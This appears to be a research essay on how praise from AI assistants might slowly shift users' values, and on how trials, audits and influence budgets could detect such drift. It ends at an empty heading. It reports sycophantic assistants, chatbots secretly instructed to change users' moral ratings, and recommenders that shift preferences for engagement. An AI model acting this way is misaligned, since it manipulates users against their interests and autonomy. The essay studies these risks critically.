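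The satisfaction result was exploratory and needs to be replicated. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the assistant came close to making people feel as understood as their friends did. For Ruth, that would mean going to the same dinners but enjoying them a little less. People can enjoy something less without valuing it less, and the trial didn't measure how much participants valued friendship.

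An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how this might begin. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant about a personal problem, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it, and they felt less need to discuss it further. If they then didn't talk to that person, they would miss the chance to find out that they had overestimated the effort.

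Token programmes raised the possibility that rewards weaken over time. In this trial, participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. Other reactions, such as how good people felt after a chat, stayed level or declined slightly. Approval therefore kept its appeal for three weeks, but the trial was too short to show whether it would do so for a year.

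Many people would choose a sycophantic assistant. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Does praise from a machine motivate people?

Praise can only motivate people if they care about it, and they seem to care less when it comes from an AI. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for either a human or an AI grader. Those with a human grader reported being significantly happier about a high score, regardless of what they were paid. They also wrote better captions, after controlling for length.

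Some students find an AI tutor less rewarding because it isn't human, while others prefer it for the same reason. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes computer science students who worked with one tutor they believed was human and another they believed was an AI. Eleven questioned whether an AI could offer real care, and four found the human more motivating, but five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human. According to cognitive evaluation theory, praise should do less harm to interest when it comes with less pressure, so an AI's compliments might be less motivating but also less harmful. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from interviews with a small group of students.

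Pretending that praise comes from a person could backfire. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) compared programming students who were told their feedback came from a human teaching assistant with students who knew it came from an AI. In the human group, 46% didn't believe what they were told. These students reported the least interest in the tasks, averaging 3.83, compared with 4.52 for those who believed it and 4.22 and 4.37 for the two AI groups. However, belief wasn't randomly assigned, and students who were already keen may have been more likely to believe.

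*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026) reports a randomised trial that avoids this problem by using real feedback from both sources. University students wrote an essay and, a week later, received comments from a teacher, comments from an AI, or no substantive feedback. The analysis covered 287 students. Teacher and AI comments improved the revised essays by about the same amount. Students reported the most intrinsic motivation after comments from the teacher, less after comments from the AI, and the least after no substantive feedback.

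The AI commented on the argument, evidence and clarity, so it mostly gave the kind of information that usually increases interest. Students who felt more connected to the source of their feedback also tended to be more motivated, which may explain the teacher's advantage. But one teacher wrote all the human comments, and the students got only one round of feedback. People could come to feel more connected to an assistant they talk to every day.

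Help from an AI can have the opposite effect. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments in which 3,562 people did tasks such as drafting emails and brainstorming ideas. AI help improved the work. But when people then had to do a task without it, their intrinsic motivation was 11% lower and their boredom 20% higher, according to Fortune (2025). This may be a contrast effect, with the AI's help in place of a reward. Ruth's assistant both helps and praises her, so its help might make working without help less appealing even while its praise makes her keener to finish things.

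Longer studies in education have found more encouraging results. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes studies of eight- to twelve-week language courses that used Duolingo alongside other AI tools. The studies reported increased motivation, which one attributed to students feeling more in control, less anxious and more confident. The courses combined instruction, AI feedback and an app with points and streaks, so we can't tell what the points and streaks contributed.

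### Did anyone's values change?

Two studies of assistants measured something close to values after the conversation ended. In one, by Rahman and colleagues, the shift towards achievement and power had faded by the next task. People's ratings of the assistant didn't predict who had shifted, so asking Ruth whether she likes or trusts hers wouldn't reliably show whether it had influenced her.

The other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found a change that lasted. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral they found situations such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the situations with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the situations again.

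Ratings of the situations that people had judged harshly and the chatbot had defended fell from about 7.5 to 6.8 on a nine-point scale. Ratings of the comparison situations didn't change significantly. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

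Despite the paper's title, these changes were in people's judgements of particular situations, like the students' opinions of the festival in Hawaii. People rated the same situations again, so we don't know whether they would have judged a new case of favouritism more leniently. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders showed no consistent lasting change. The chatbot also persuaded them by arguing with them and didn't reward them for agreeing.

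The table sets out what the main experiments measured, and when they last measured it.

| Study | What differed between conditions | What the researchers measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval of the user's conduct | Feeling in the right, willingness to apologise | Straight after the reply or chat |
| Shen and colleagues | Hidden goal, personal profile | Beliefs | Straight after the chat |
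| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden goal, list of tactics | Imaginary choices | Straight after the chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Approval over three weeks | Reliance, satisfaction with social life | End of the three weeks |
| Liu and Shi | Source of feedback | Essay quality, intrinsic motivation | Same session as the feedback |
| Wu and colleagues | Help from an AI | Intrinsic motivation, boredom | Around the next task |
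| Rahman and colleagues | Conversation or fixed text | Priorities among values | One task after the chat |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral persuasion | Judgements of particular situations | Two weeks after the chat |

None of these experiments varied an assistant's rewards and then measured people's values after the rewards had stopped. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. varied approval but didn't measure values or follow up with people later. Rahman et al. and Teng et al. followed up with people after the conversation but hadn't varied rewards.

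These experiments also differed from Ruth's case because the sycophantic assistants supported whatever people told them, while hers praises one part of her life and ignores another. Peterson showed that models can praise selectively, but tested only the models' replies, not their effect on people. To find out whether selective praise changes anyone's priorities, researchers would have to give it to some users and not others for months, and then take it away.

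## When is a change of values through rewards a harm?

Whether a change of values is a harm depends on what the new values are like to live by and on how the person came to hold them. People change what they care about throughout their lives, often because somebody encouraged them, and many are glad of it. If someone ran that trial and found that months of selective praise left people like Ruth caring more about work and less about their friends, that wouldn't by itself show that the praise had harmed them.

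### Value capture

A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen planned a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than friendship, which they had no similar way to measure.

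Nguyen defines value capture as a process that starts with a person whose values are rich or subtle, or still being worked out. They find in their surroundings a simpler version of those values, often a number. That version, unchanged, then comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life, or, as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over". Nguyen argues separately that capture makes people's lives worse, which isn't part of the definition, and accepts that it is sometimes worthwhile overall.

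Using a score isn't enough to count as value capture. Someone who wants to be healthier may aim for a step count because "health" is too vague to act on each morning. If they ask themselves after a few months whether they feel any better, and drop the target if they don't, they are still guided by their fuller idea of health. Nguyen explains the difference in *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a Tanner Humanities Center interview about the 2026 book *The Score*. A person who works for money to support their family and their art can step back and judge whether the job is worth it. Someone who has come to care only about money can no longer step back in this way.

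Capture can also leave a person's stated values unchanged. Nguyen imagines an academic who says throughout a long career that what matters is truth and understanding, but judges every article by how often others cite it. Ruth could keep saying that a good day includes both useful work and friends, but judge each day by what the assistant praised.

### Why a standard score fits nobody exactly

Nguyen's argument that capture makes lives worse rests on an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. People find out what to care about partly by trying a goal, living with it, and treating interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed for harder and harder grades, as most beginners do, and was miserable. The trips became restful when he aimed instead to climb elegant routes with as much control as possible, though other climbers thrive on pursuing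 grades.

Institutions can't adjust their scores like this, because they need a score to mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen compares two English measures of land. A hide was the amount needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres without knowing whether the land could support a family. Step counts and school grades are standardized like acres, so they leave out what varies from person to person, including some of what each person has reason to care about.

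Nguyen's main evidence that capture happens comes from American law schools. Before *US News & World Report* began ranking them, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied applicants' online discussions and found that most came to aim simply for the highest-ranked school. Some did so because employers also look at the rankings, but a majority seemed to care about the rank itself. The discussions are good evidence of what applicants aimed for, but they can't show whether the applicants' lives went worse as a result. That part of Nguyen's case still depends on the argument about fit.

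### Does a tailored score fit better?

Nguyen complains that people who undergo value capture get their values "off the rack". An AI assistant could instead tailor values to each person. It might notice that Ruth enjoys explaining contracts but hates drafting them, and adjust its praise to match.

A score can fit badly because somebody else devised it, or because it has to work for a great many people. Nguyen separates the two problems with a slightly fictionalised story about humanities staff who agreed on their own shared targets for their university, but left out creativity because nobody could track it across departments. A score tailored to Ruth doesn't have to work for anyone else, but somebody else still devised it. Nguyen doesn't discuss tailored scores, but by this reasoning tailoring removes only the second problem.

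How much the score helps Ruth depends on what the assistant fits it to. If the assistant learned which kinds of day left her rested and interested, and she could change the score whenever she liked, it would help her do what Millgram describes. But training on ratings or usage favours whatever gets a response from her, so a score built that way would be fitted to keep her responding, even at the expense of her interests.

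This second kind of tailoring could be worse than a standard score, because it could remove the warning signs. Nguyen stopped chasing grades because it was miserable. An assistant that changed its praise whenever Ruth started to get bored would spare her the boredom that might have made her reconsider. Her friends would also find it harder to see what she was chasing, whereas anyone on holiday with John and Shelley could see the Fitbits.

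It also matters whether Ruth can stop using the assistant. Nguyen points out that scores in games are as crude as those in institutions, but players can quit, switch games or change the rules, while a student can't opt out of a grade average. Ruth's assistant is more like a game if she chose it herself than if her employer requires her to use it.

### Ridge's defence of simplified values

The philosopher Michael Ridge gives the best-developed reply in *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), which answers an earlier version of Nguyen's argument. Ridge points out that "wrong values" can mean two things. A value can be wrong because it is mistaken about what is good, or because living by it makes a person's life go worse. The two usually go together, but Ridge argues that a value can be wrong in one sense and not the other.

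Ridge's example is someone who enjoys wine with dinner and would ideally drink in moderation, but who has binged in the past and is at high risk of alcoholism. One drink barely adds to the risk, so having one seems reasonable each time. With made-up numbers, suppose a drink gives her 10 units of pleasure that day and takes 0.1 units off every later day. On any day, drinking leaves her 10 units better off that day. But if she drinks daily, from day 102 onwards she is worse off, even with that day's drink, than if she had never started.

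She would do better to believe that a drink is never worth the risk. That is false, because an occasional drink would be fine, but believing it would protect her. Ridge suggests that an app could help her keep believing it. One such app, Nomo, counts sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. The capture would then be good for her because it replaced her subtler, more accurate view.

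Ridge also mentions some evidence that people who believe a single drink will ruin them are more likely to binge after a slip, much as some app users give up after losing a streak. A less absolute rule might be safer.

Nguyen's 2024 paper doesn't answer Ridge directly, but it suggests a reply. If the drinker adopts the rule because she knows her own weakness, and can still drop it, she is using a simple target to serve her fuller values, and Nguyen wouldn't call that capture. Ridge could answer that the rule only works if she doesn't reconsider it every time someone offers her wine. She could meet both concerns by reviewing the rule occasionally, when no one is offering her wine.

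This defence applies to people who choose a simple rule to escape a trap they recognise. It does little to justify what Ruth's assistant did, because Ruth never decided that work should come before her friends, and going to dinner wasn't a temptation she needed protection from.

### Five tests for acceptable influence

Consider two other users. Tomas asks his assistant to praise him and give him points whenever he exercises. Leila talks to hers about many things, but her chats are longest when she analyses her quarrels with her sister. She doesn't know that the assistant praises her most when she does this. A year later, Tomas says fitness has become important to him, and Leila says the same about understanding people's motives.

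| Test | Tomas | Leila | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person consent? | Yes | No | People can agree to something that suits them badly |
| Do they know how the rewards work? | Yes, if he knows the rule for earning points | No | Scores can capture people who understand them |
| Do they approve on reflection? | Probably | Quite possibly | The rewards may have changed how they judge |
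| Would their earlier self approve? | Yes, of the exercise | Probably not | It can block growth that nobody could foresee |
| Is their life going better? | Depends on whether he is fitter or worn out | Depends on what happened with her sister | It can excuse secret influence that turns out well |

The clearest difference between the two cases is consent. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which is about decisions made by automated systems, sets out the usual conditions that consent must be voluntary and informed, and that people can't consent to something they are unaware of. Leila therefore could not have consented. Tomas consented to being nudged into exercise, but he may not have expected to care so much about points that he would run on a sore knee. Nguyen compares this kind of agreement to accepting a software licence, where the only choice is to accept everything or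 refuse. Tomas's consent would mean more if he could keep changing what earned points.

Transparency protects people from rewards that work only when they don't know the reason for them. If Leila learned why the assistant kept calling her perceptive about her sister, the compliments would probably appeal to her much less. But John and Shelley gave up the opera even though they could see exactly what their Fitbits counted.

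Asking what the earlier self would have wanted also protects Leila, but it can rule out good changes too. For about twenty years, Nguyen avoided most physical activity, thinking of it as burning calories on a treadmill. That younger self could easily have turned down a life with so much climbing in it, without knowing what climbing had to offer.

Of the five tests, only the well-being test directly assesses how the person's life is going. It could show that Tomas should stop even though he consented. For Leila, the result would depend on whether she came to understand her sister better or spent a year rehearsing grievances. Even if she ended up better off, the company behind her assistant would bear some blame, because she never had the chance to refuse.

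### When the reward has changed the judge

Approval on reflection is an attractive test because it lets the person concerned decide whether the change was a harm. Kanwal and Tran include it among their aims for AI systems that influence what people want. But as with Ruth, the praise may have changed the person who is reflecting. Suppose Leila used to care more about getting on with her sister than about analysing her, and a year of praise has reversed those priorities. She will judge the year by her new priorities, so she would be glad of it whether it had been good or bad for her.

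The reflection test can fail even when the person's judgment hasn't changed, because the values people endorse may not be the ones that guide their decisions. Nguyen's academic could reflect sincerely on truth and understanding, approve of both, and go back to pursuing citations.

Giving people more information solves only part of the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning from value change. If Leila had only learned something new about her sister, her later view would be better informed than her earlier one, and we would have a reason to defer to it. If her underlying concerns have changed, neither view is better informed, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

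But we can't dismiss people's approval whenever something has changed how they judge, because that would condemn most education. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and other institutions deliberately try to develop values such as fairness and tolerance, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling the two kinds apart requires understanding what caused each change.

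For Leila, that means asking about the praise as well as its result. Someone could tell her how the assistant had handed out its compliments, then ask why she still thinks the analysis matters. She might reply that she now sees how her parents played her and her sibling off against each other. That reason doesn't depend on the praise. If she could say only that she seems to have a gift for this, she would be repeating the assistant's compliment.

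### Holding people to their old values

According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values, but they should also avoid preventing legitimate ones. A cautious company that decided its assistant should never change anyone's values, and should serve the ones each user started with, would risk preventing legitimate changes.

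Doing both is difficult, and the philosopher Benjamin Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), he imagines an assistant that keeps one model of who the user is and another of who they want to be, and gives advice that moves the user from the first toward the second. In his example, a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to the diet asks whether to eat a meat dish a generous host has cooked. The assistant reminds her of her vegetarian ideal, and she replies that this ideal isn't hers.

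She may be right, either because the assistant misunderstood her from the start or because her values have changed. Or she may still hold the ideal and be making excuses. An assistant that sticks to its model of her ("drops anchor") will treat real growth as weakness, while one that accepts whatever she says ("chases the horizon") will help her rationalize giving up any ideal.

Lang proposes that the assistant reason with the user by asking what she used to believe, what has changed and how she feels about it. If a change is sudden, large and hard to account for, the assistant should demand a better explanation and wait for one before updating its model of her, but it should not overrule her decision.

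This seems sensible for the vegetarian but would work less well for Ruth. Her priorities would have shifted a little at a time, with a plausible reason at every step, so the assistant would have had little cause to question them. The assistant might also have caused the shift. Lang does discuss the risk that users will believe what an assistant tells them about themselves, and so make it true. Lang proposes letting users choose how strongly the assistant influences them and making restraint the default, but concedes that a personalised assistant's influence may be hard to predict.

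*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses a simulation to explore what happens when assistants hold users to their earlier values. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave each of 1,000 simulated users an assistant with a stored model of the user's values. At every step, users adapted to changing circumstances, moved towards their neighbours' values and varied a little at random, while the assistant pulled them back towards its stored model. The assistant updated the model only gradually, so it always lagged slightly behind the user's current values.

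For a single user in steadily changing circumstances, the researchers worked out how far behind the user ends up, which in steps is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\,w}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its model, and $w$ is how quickly the user adapts. With the simulation's standard settings ($\alpha$ = 0.1, $\lambda$ = 0.1, $w$ = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. Raising the pull to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. Keeping the pull at 0.1 but updating the model five times as fast reduces the lag to 24 steps.

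Users may not notice the harm. In the simulation, people use an assistant more when its model of them is accurate, and a strong pull keeps user and model close together even when both are out of date. After a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, users with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. The researchers suggest weakening the pull and updating the model faster while a user is adjusting.

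The simulation didn't involve real people or rewards, and the pull it was meant to study was built in as an assumption. But an assistant could exert such a pull through praise. If Ruth once told her assistant that she wanted a promotion, it might keep praising her progress long after she had begun to doubt that she wanted the job.

The model also treats every change in circumstances as one that people ought to adapt to. Its researchers acknowledge that this is a serious limitation, and that attachment to old values could protect people if, for example, a society were abandoning human rights. An assistant could similarly help Ruth by remembering the two evenings a week she used to keep for her friends and asking whether she had meant to give them up.

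### Parents, teachers and friends

Praise from parents would do badly on several of the five tests. Small children don't consent to it, don't know what their parents are trying to achieve, and have hardly any earlier self to consult. We accept it partly because children have to get their first values from somewhere, and partly because we expect parents to want what is good for the child and eventually to stop guiding the child's values. Nguyen tells a similar story about learning to love jazz from a friend. She talked about what thrilled her in it, but would have been disappointed if Nguyen had valued exactly the same things ten years later.

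Ruth is an adult who already has values, so the first excuse doesn't apply to her assistant. The second depends on motive. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses performative power, a measure of how much a company can benefit by steering its customers towards more profitable behaviour. Parents and friends can have selfish motives too, such as wanting a doctor in the family or a drinking companion. But few of them gain more with every hour the other person spends talking to them, as a company might.

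The difference in scale is easier to see. A teacher with odd ideas about what deserves praise affects a few dozen pupils a year, who also have other teachers. If one assistant's training makes it favour talk about work, it could push millions of people in the same direction. Lang argues that assistants tailored to each person's values would be less dangerous in this respect than a single central system, and that advertisers, political campaigns and friends already influence us all the time. The first argument is reassuring only if the tailoring follows each person's values. Assistants could instead tailor their praise to keep people talking, giving each person different compliments for the same commercial reason.

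People can also hold a parent, teacher or friend to account. A pupil's family can complain to the school, and if a friend only ever praised Ruth's work, their other friends would eventually object. Her assistant praises her in private, and neither she nor her friends can see what its training rewarded. Unlike a child, she can leave, but she may never find a reason to if the praise is pleasant and nobody else hears it.

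## How could a slow shift in users' values be detected?

Suppose Ruth filled in a questionnaire about her values on the day she started using her assistant and again a year later, and the second time she ranked achievement further above friendship. Her priorities would have changed, but we wouldn't know whether the praise had changed them. Researchers have better ways to find out, though none is enough on its own.

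### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People's values change even without an assistant's influence. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used data on 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. As people got older, achievement and power mattered less to them, while helping others, security and tradition mattered more. So if Ruth is in her thirties, we would expect achievement to become a little less important to her anyway. If the praise kept its importance level, her two questionnaires would match, and comparing them would miss the effect of the praise.

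Answers can also drift within half an hour. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where a session typically lasted 29 minutes, the answers of people who only read a fixed text also shifted gradually towards personal concerns over the three questionnaires.

Repeated use of an assistant can change how people see it, even without personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) recruited 992 people for five daily conversations with an assistant about relationships. Some had an assistant that remembered earlier chats, some had one with a profile of them, and some had one with neither. How close people felt to the assistant, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Following only the people with personalised assistants could have made the whole change look like an effect of personalisation.

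Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people choose their assistants. Someone who already puts work first is more likely to pick one that reviews finished tasks. Their values might also have changed differently even without the assistant. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study of English police trainees which suggests that people who already hold certain values are more likely to develop them further in training. Comparing heavy users with light ones has the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues, who assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how much to chat. The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chatted more had worse outcomes, but they may have chatted more because they were already doing badly.

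Asking people questions can change them too. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 trials that compared people who answered questions about their health or habits with people who didn't. Answering changed later behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations on average. The six trials with plans registered in advance showed no effect, so the true figure may be zero. But an effect of 0.06 would be more than half the size of a 0.1 standard deviation shift in values, which a researcher might be trying to detect.

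If everyone in a study answers the same questions, most of this effect cancels out, unless the questions change how people respond to the praise. For example, a monthly question about friendship might remind Ruth to ring her friends, and so protect her from the change the researchers wanted to measure. They could check for this by questioning some people only at the end.

### Auditing what the assistant praises

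An auditor can learn a good deal without studying any users. They can send the assistant pairs of messages that differ only in the user's stated aim, such as "I'm hoping to finish the report tonight" and "I'm hoping to see my friends tonight", and count how often it praises each one. The assistant's answers vary, so the auditor has to send each pair many times.

Peterson's audit did much the same with single plans. For Ruth, the most informative pairs describe opposite choices, such as "I skipped dinner to finish the report" and "I left the report and went to dinner". An assistant that praises both is sycophantic, but if it praises only the first, it is rewarding her for putting work first.

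An auditor could look for tailoring by setting up test accounts with different histories. One simulated user might thank the assistant whenever it praised her work, while another ignored the praise. If the assistant later responded to identical messages from the two accounts with different praise, it would have adapted to what each user responded to.

An audit may need to record which subjects the assistant raises and how long it spends on them, as well as count its compliments. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's priorities shifted even though the models were instructed not to recommend anything, so an auditor who searched those chats for recommendations would probably have found very little. A skew toward certain subjects could reach many people, because each model's replies to different participants were far more alike than the participants' own messages.

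An audit can establish what earns praise. Whether anybody's priorities move as a result is a question about people, so it takes a trial.

### Withholding praise at random

A company could switch off the praise for a randomly chosen group of users and keep everything else the same, including the task list and reminders. Ageing, promotions and friends moving away would then affect both groups about equally. The effect of the praise would be the change in the praised group's values minus the change in the other group's. If the value users placed on achievement rose by 0.05 standard deviations with praise and fell by 0.05 without it, the effect would be 0.10, although neither group had changed much.

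The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful model because it had several comparison groups. The group without any AI also differed from the others in filling in only the first and last surveys. The neutral assistant gave a cleaner comparison, since its users had just as many conversations and questions. A trial for people like Ruth could add an assistant that praised dinners as readily as finished tasks, to separate the effect of selective praise from that of praise in general.

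Tailoring makes the results harder to interpret. If the assistant pushes Ruth towards work and another user away from it, the average importance they place on work can stay the same even though both have changed. Researchers would have to record what the assistant praised in each person and test whether that person moved in that direction. They would also need this record for the unpraised group, so that group's assistant would have to log what it would have praised without giving the praise.

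Researchers also need to follow up with people who drop out. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session, which is reasonable for a five-day study. Over a year, the same rule could leave mostly people who like praise in the group that receives it.

### Ending the praise and measuring somewhere else

To test the strong claim, researchers would then have to stop the praise and measure users' values again, perhaps after one month, three months and a year. The later surveys should come from someone with no visible link to the assistant, like the paper form Insko's students received a week after the telephone calls. They should also cover things the assistant never logged, such as what people did with their last free Saturday and why.

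Rahman and colleagues split a standard questionnaire of 57 descriptions into three sets of 19 so that nobody could simply repeat an earlier answer. They measured each value relative to the person's average rating, the usual way to measure priorities. On that measure, concern for others appeared to fall after the chats, but the original ratings of it had hardly changed; people had just rated other things higher. A trial should report both the original and the relative ratings, to show whether Ruth cares less about her friends or more about work.

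### How many people, and for how long?

The chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the averages of two groups:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group and $d$ is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 by rounding up $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or 15.7. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power.

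A trial needs about 1,600 people per group to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose praise shifts users' values by 0.01 standard deviations a week, far too little for anyone to notice.

| Length of trial | Shift by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 3 weeks | 0.03 | 17,800 |
| 10 weeks | 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 26 weeks | 0.26 | 240 |
| 52 weeks | 0.52 | 60 |

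Doubling the length of the trial cuts the number of people needed to a quarter, so running it longer helps more here than recruiting more people. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.30 with more than 80% power while allowing for tests of several outcomes. Their study lasted five days, but a shift of 0.01 a week would take 30 weeks to get that large.

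The same rule gives the size of shift that an existing trial could have detected. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 people for four groups of about 350. A trial with groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $4/\sqrt{350}$, or 0.21 standard deviations. To reach 0.21 in three weeks, values would have to move by 0.07 a week, or 3.7 standard deviations in a year, which nobody expects praise to cause. If a trial of this size and length had measured values and found no change, that would have been almost no evidence about slow drift.

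Short trials can mislead in the other direction too. Rahman and colleagues measured a brief shift straight after a chat, and it was about as large as a year of drift in the table, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether it will last.

The table may understate how many people a trial needs. If praise loses its effect over time and the drift levels off at 0.1, even a year-long trial would need 1,600 people per group. Praise may also affect only a few users. If 2% of people shifted by one standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average shift would be 0.02, and detecting it would take about 40,000 people per group. Dropouts would raise these numbers further. Researchers can recruit somewhat fewer people by adjusting for each person's starting score. The size of the reduction depends on how well early scores predict later ones. In an Australian study that Smallenbroek and colleagues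 cite, the correlations over two years ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 depending on which value was measured, which would cut the numbers by 7% to 34%.

### Measuring influence against a baseline

A trial compares groups that really exist. A company that wanted to limit an assistant's influence would also need a measure that applied to a single user, and Kanwal and Tran propose one. They compare the preferences a person would have with the assistant with those the person would have had under some baseline:

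$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = \operatorname{dist}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the assistant's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, and "dist" is any suitable measure of distance. $\Delta_\theta$ is therefore the gap between Ruth's preferences under the assistant's policy and her preferences at the same date under the baseline policy.

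Their condition of "bounded influence" sets two limits on this gap:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

$B$ is a budget for the whole period up to time $T$, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Because the sum counts the gap at every step, lasting changes use up far more of the budget than brief ones. A shift of 0.5 that vanished after a week would add 0.5 to the sum, while a drift of 0.01 a week for a year would add 13.8, though it would end at about the same size.

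As written, the second limit caps the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.1, it would allow a jump of 0.09 in one evening, but the slow drift would exceed it in week 11. To limit speed, it would have to cap how much the gap grows at each step. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the two limits and the baseline for others to settle.

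### Estimating the shift before release

Nobody can observe the Ruth who never used the assistant, so a company would have to estimate what she would have been like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this for recommenders, the programs that choose what people see online. They trained a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model inferred each user's preferences at every step and learned how they tended to change. It could then predict how preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone released it.

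The researchers compared the predicted changes with two "safe" reference points: the preferences users started with, and those users would develop if the recommendations were random. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences were known. The table shows how much value users got from what they chose, scored by three standards.

| Recommender trained for | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
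|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with credit for the other two standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best of the three by the usual standard, engagement, because it moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The third version got about 30% less engagement than the second but did much better on the other two standards. It still did better than the second when Carroll and colleagues replaced the true preferences with their model's estimates.

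The simulation was designed to reward recommenders for shifting users' preferences, so it can't show how often real recommenders do this. The method also assumes a rule for how people's choices follow from their preferences, which is a strong assumption even for someone picking a video from a list. Ruth's assistant doesn't offer her a list, and what she types about her evening is much weaker evidence of what she wants.

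### Who chooses the baseline?

How much an assistant appears to have influenced a user depends on the baseline. Suppose that after a year of praise from an assistant, achievement matters 0.15 standard deviations more to Ruth than it did before. With the same assistant but no praise, its importance to her would have risen by 0.05, because the assistant also makes her work easier. With no assistant, it would have fallen by 0.05. The measured influence is then 0.15 against her starting point, 0.10 against the assistant without praise, and 0.20 against no assistant. A company that picked the baseline after seeing these figures would have an incentive to choose the one that gives the smallest influence.

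Each baseline can go wrong. Comparing Ruth with her starting point treats all change as suspect, including the change that comes with age. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing her with how she would be without an assistant fails when someone's life is already heading towards harm. An assistant that helped a heavy drinker to stop would use up its influence budget in doing so. For teaching, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute for an ideal they couldn't test, a user who knows about everything on offer and chooses freely. Random praise would be a poor baseline for Ruth, because unpredictable rewards can have effects of their own.

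The best baseline for testing whether praise changes values is the same assistant without the praise. Researchers can measure it in a real group of people, and it isolates the effect of praise. It can't show whether the assistant as a whole has changed Ruth, which would require a comparison with people who don't use one. A trial could include both comparisons, provided the researchers announced beforehand which one they would use to answer each question. Neither would settle which changes are welcome, and the people whose values are at stake have a better claim to decide that than the company does.

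### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

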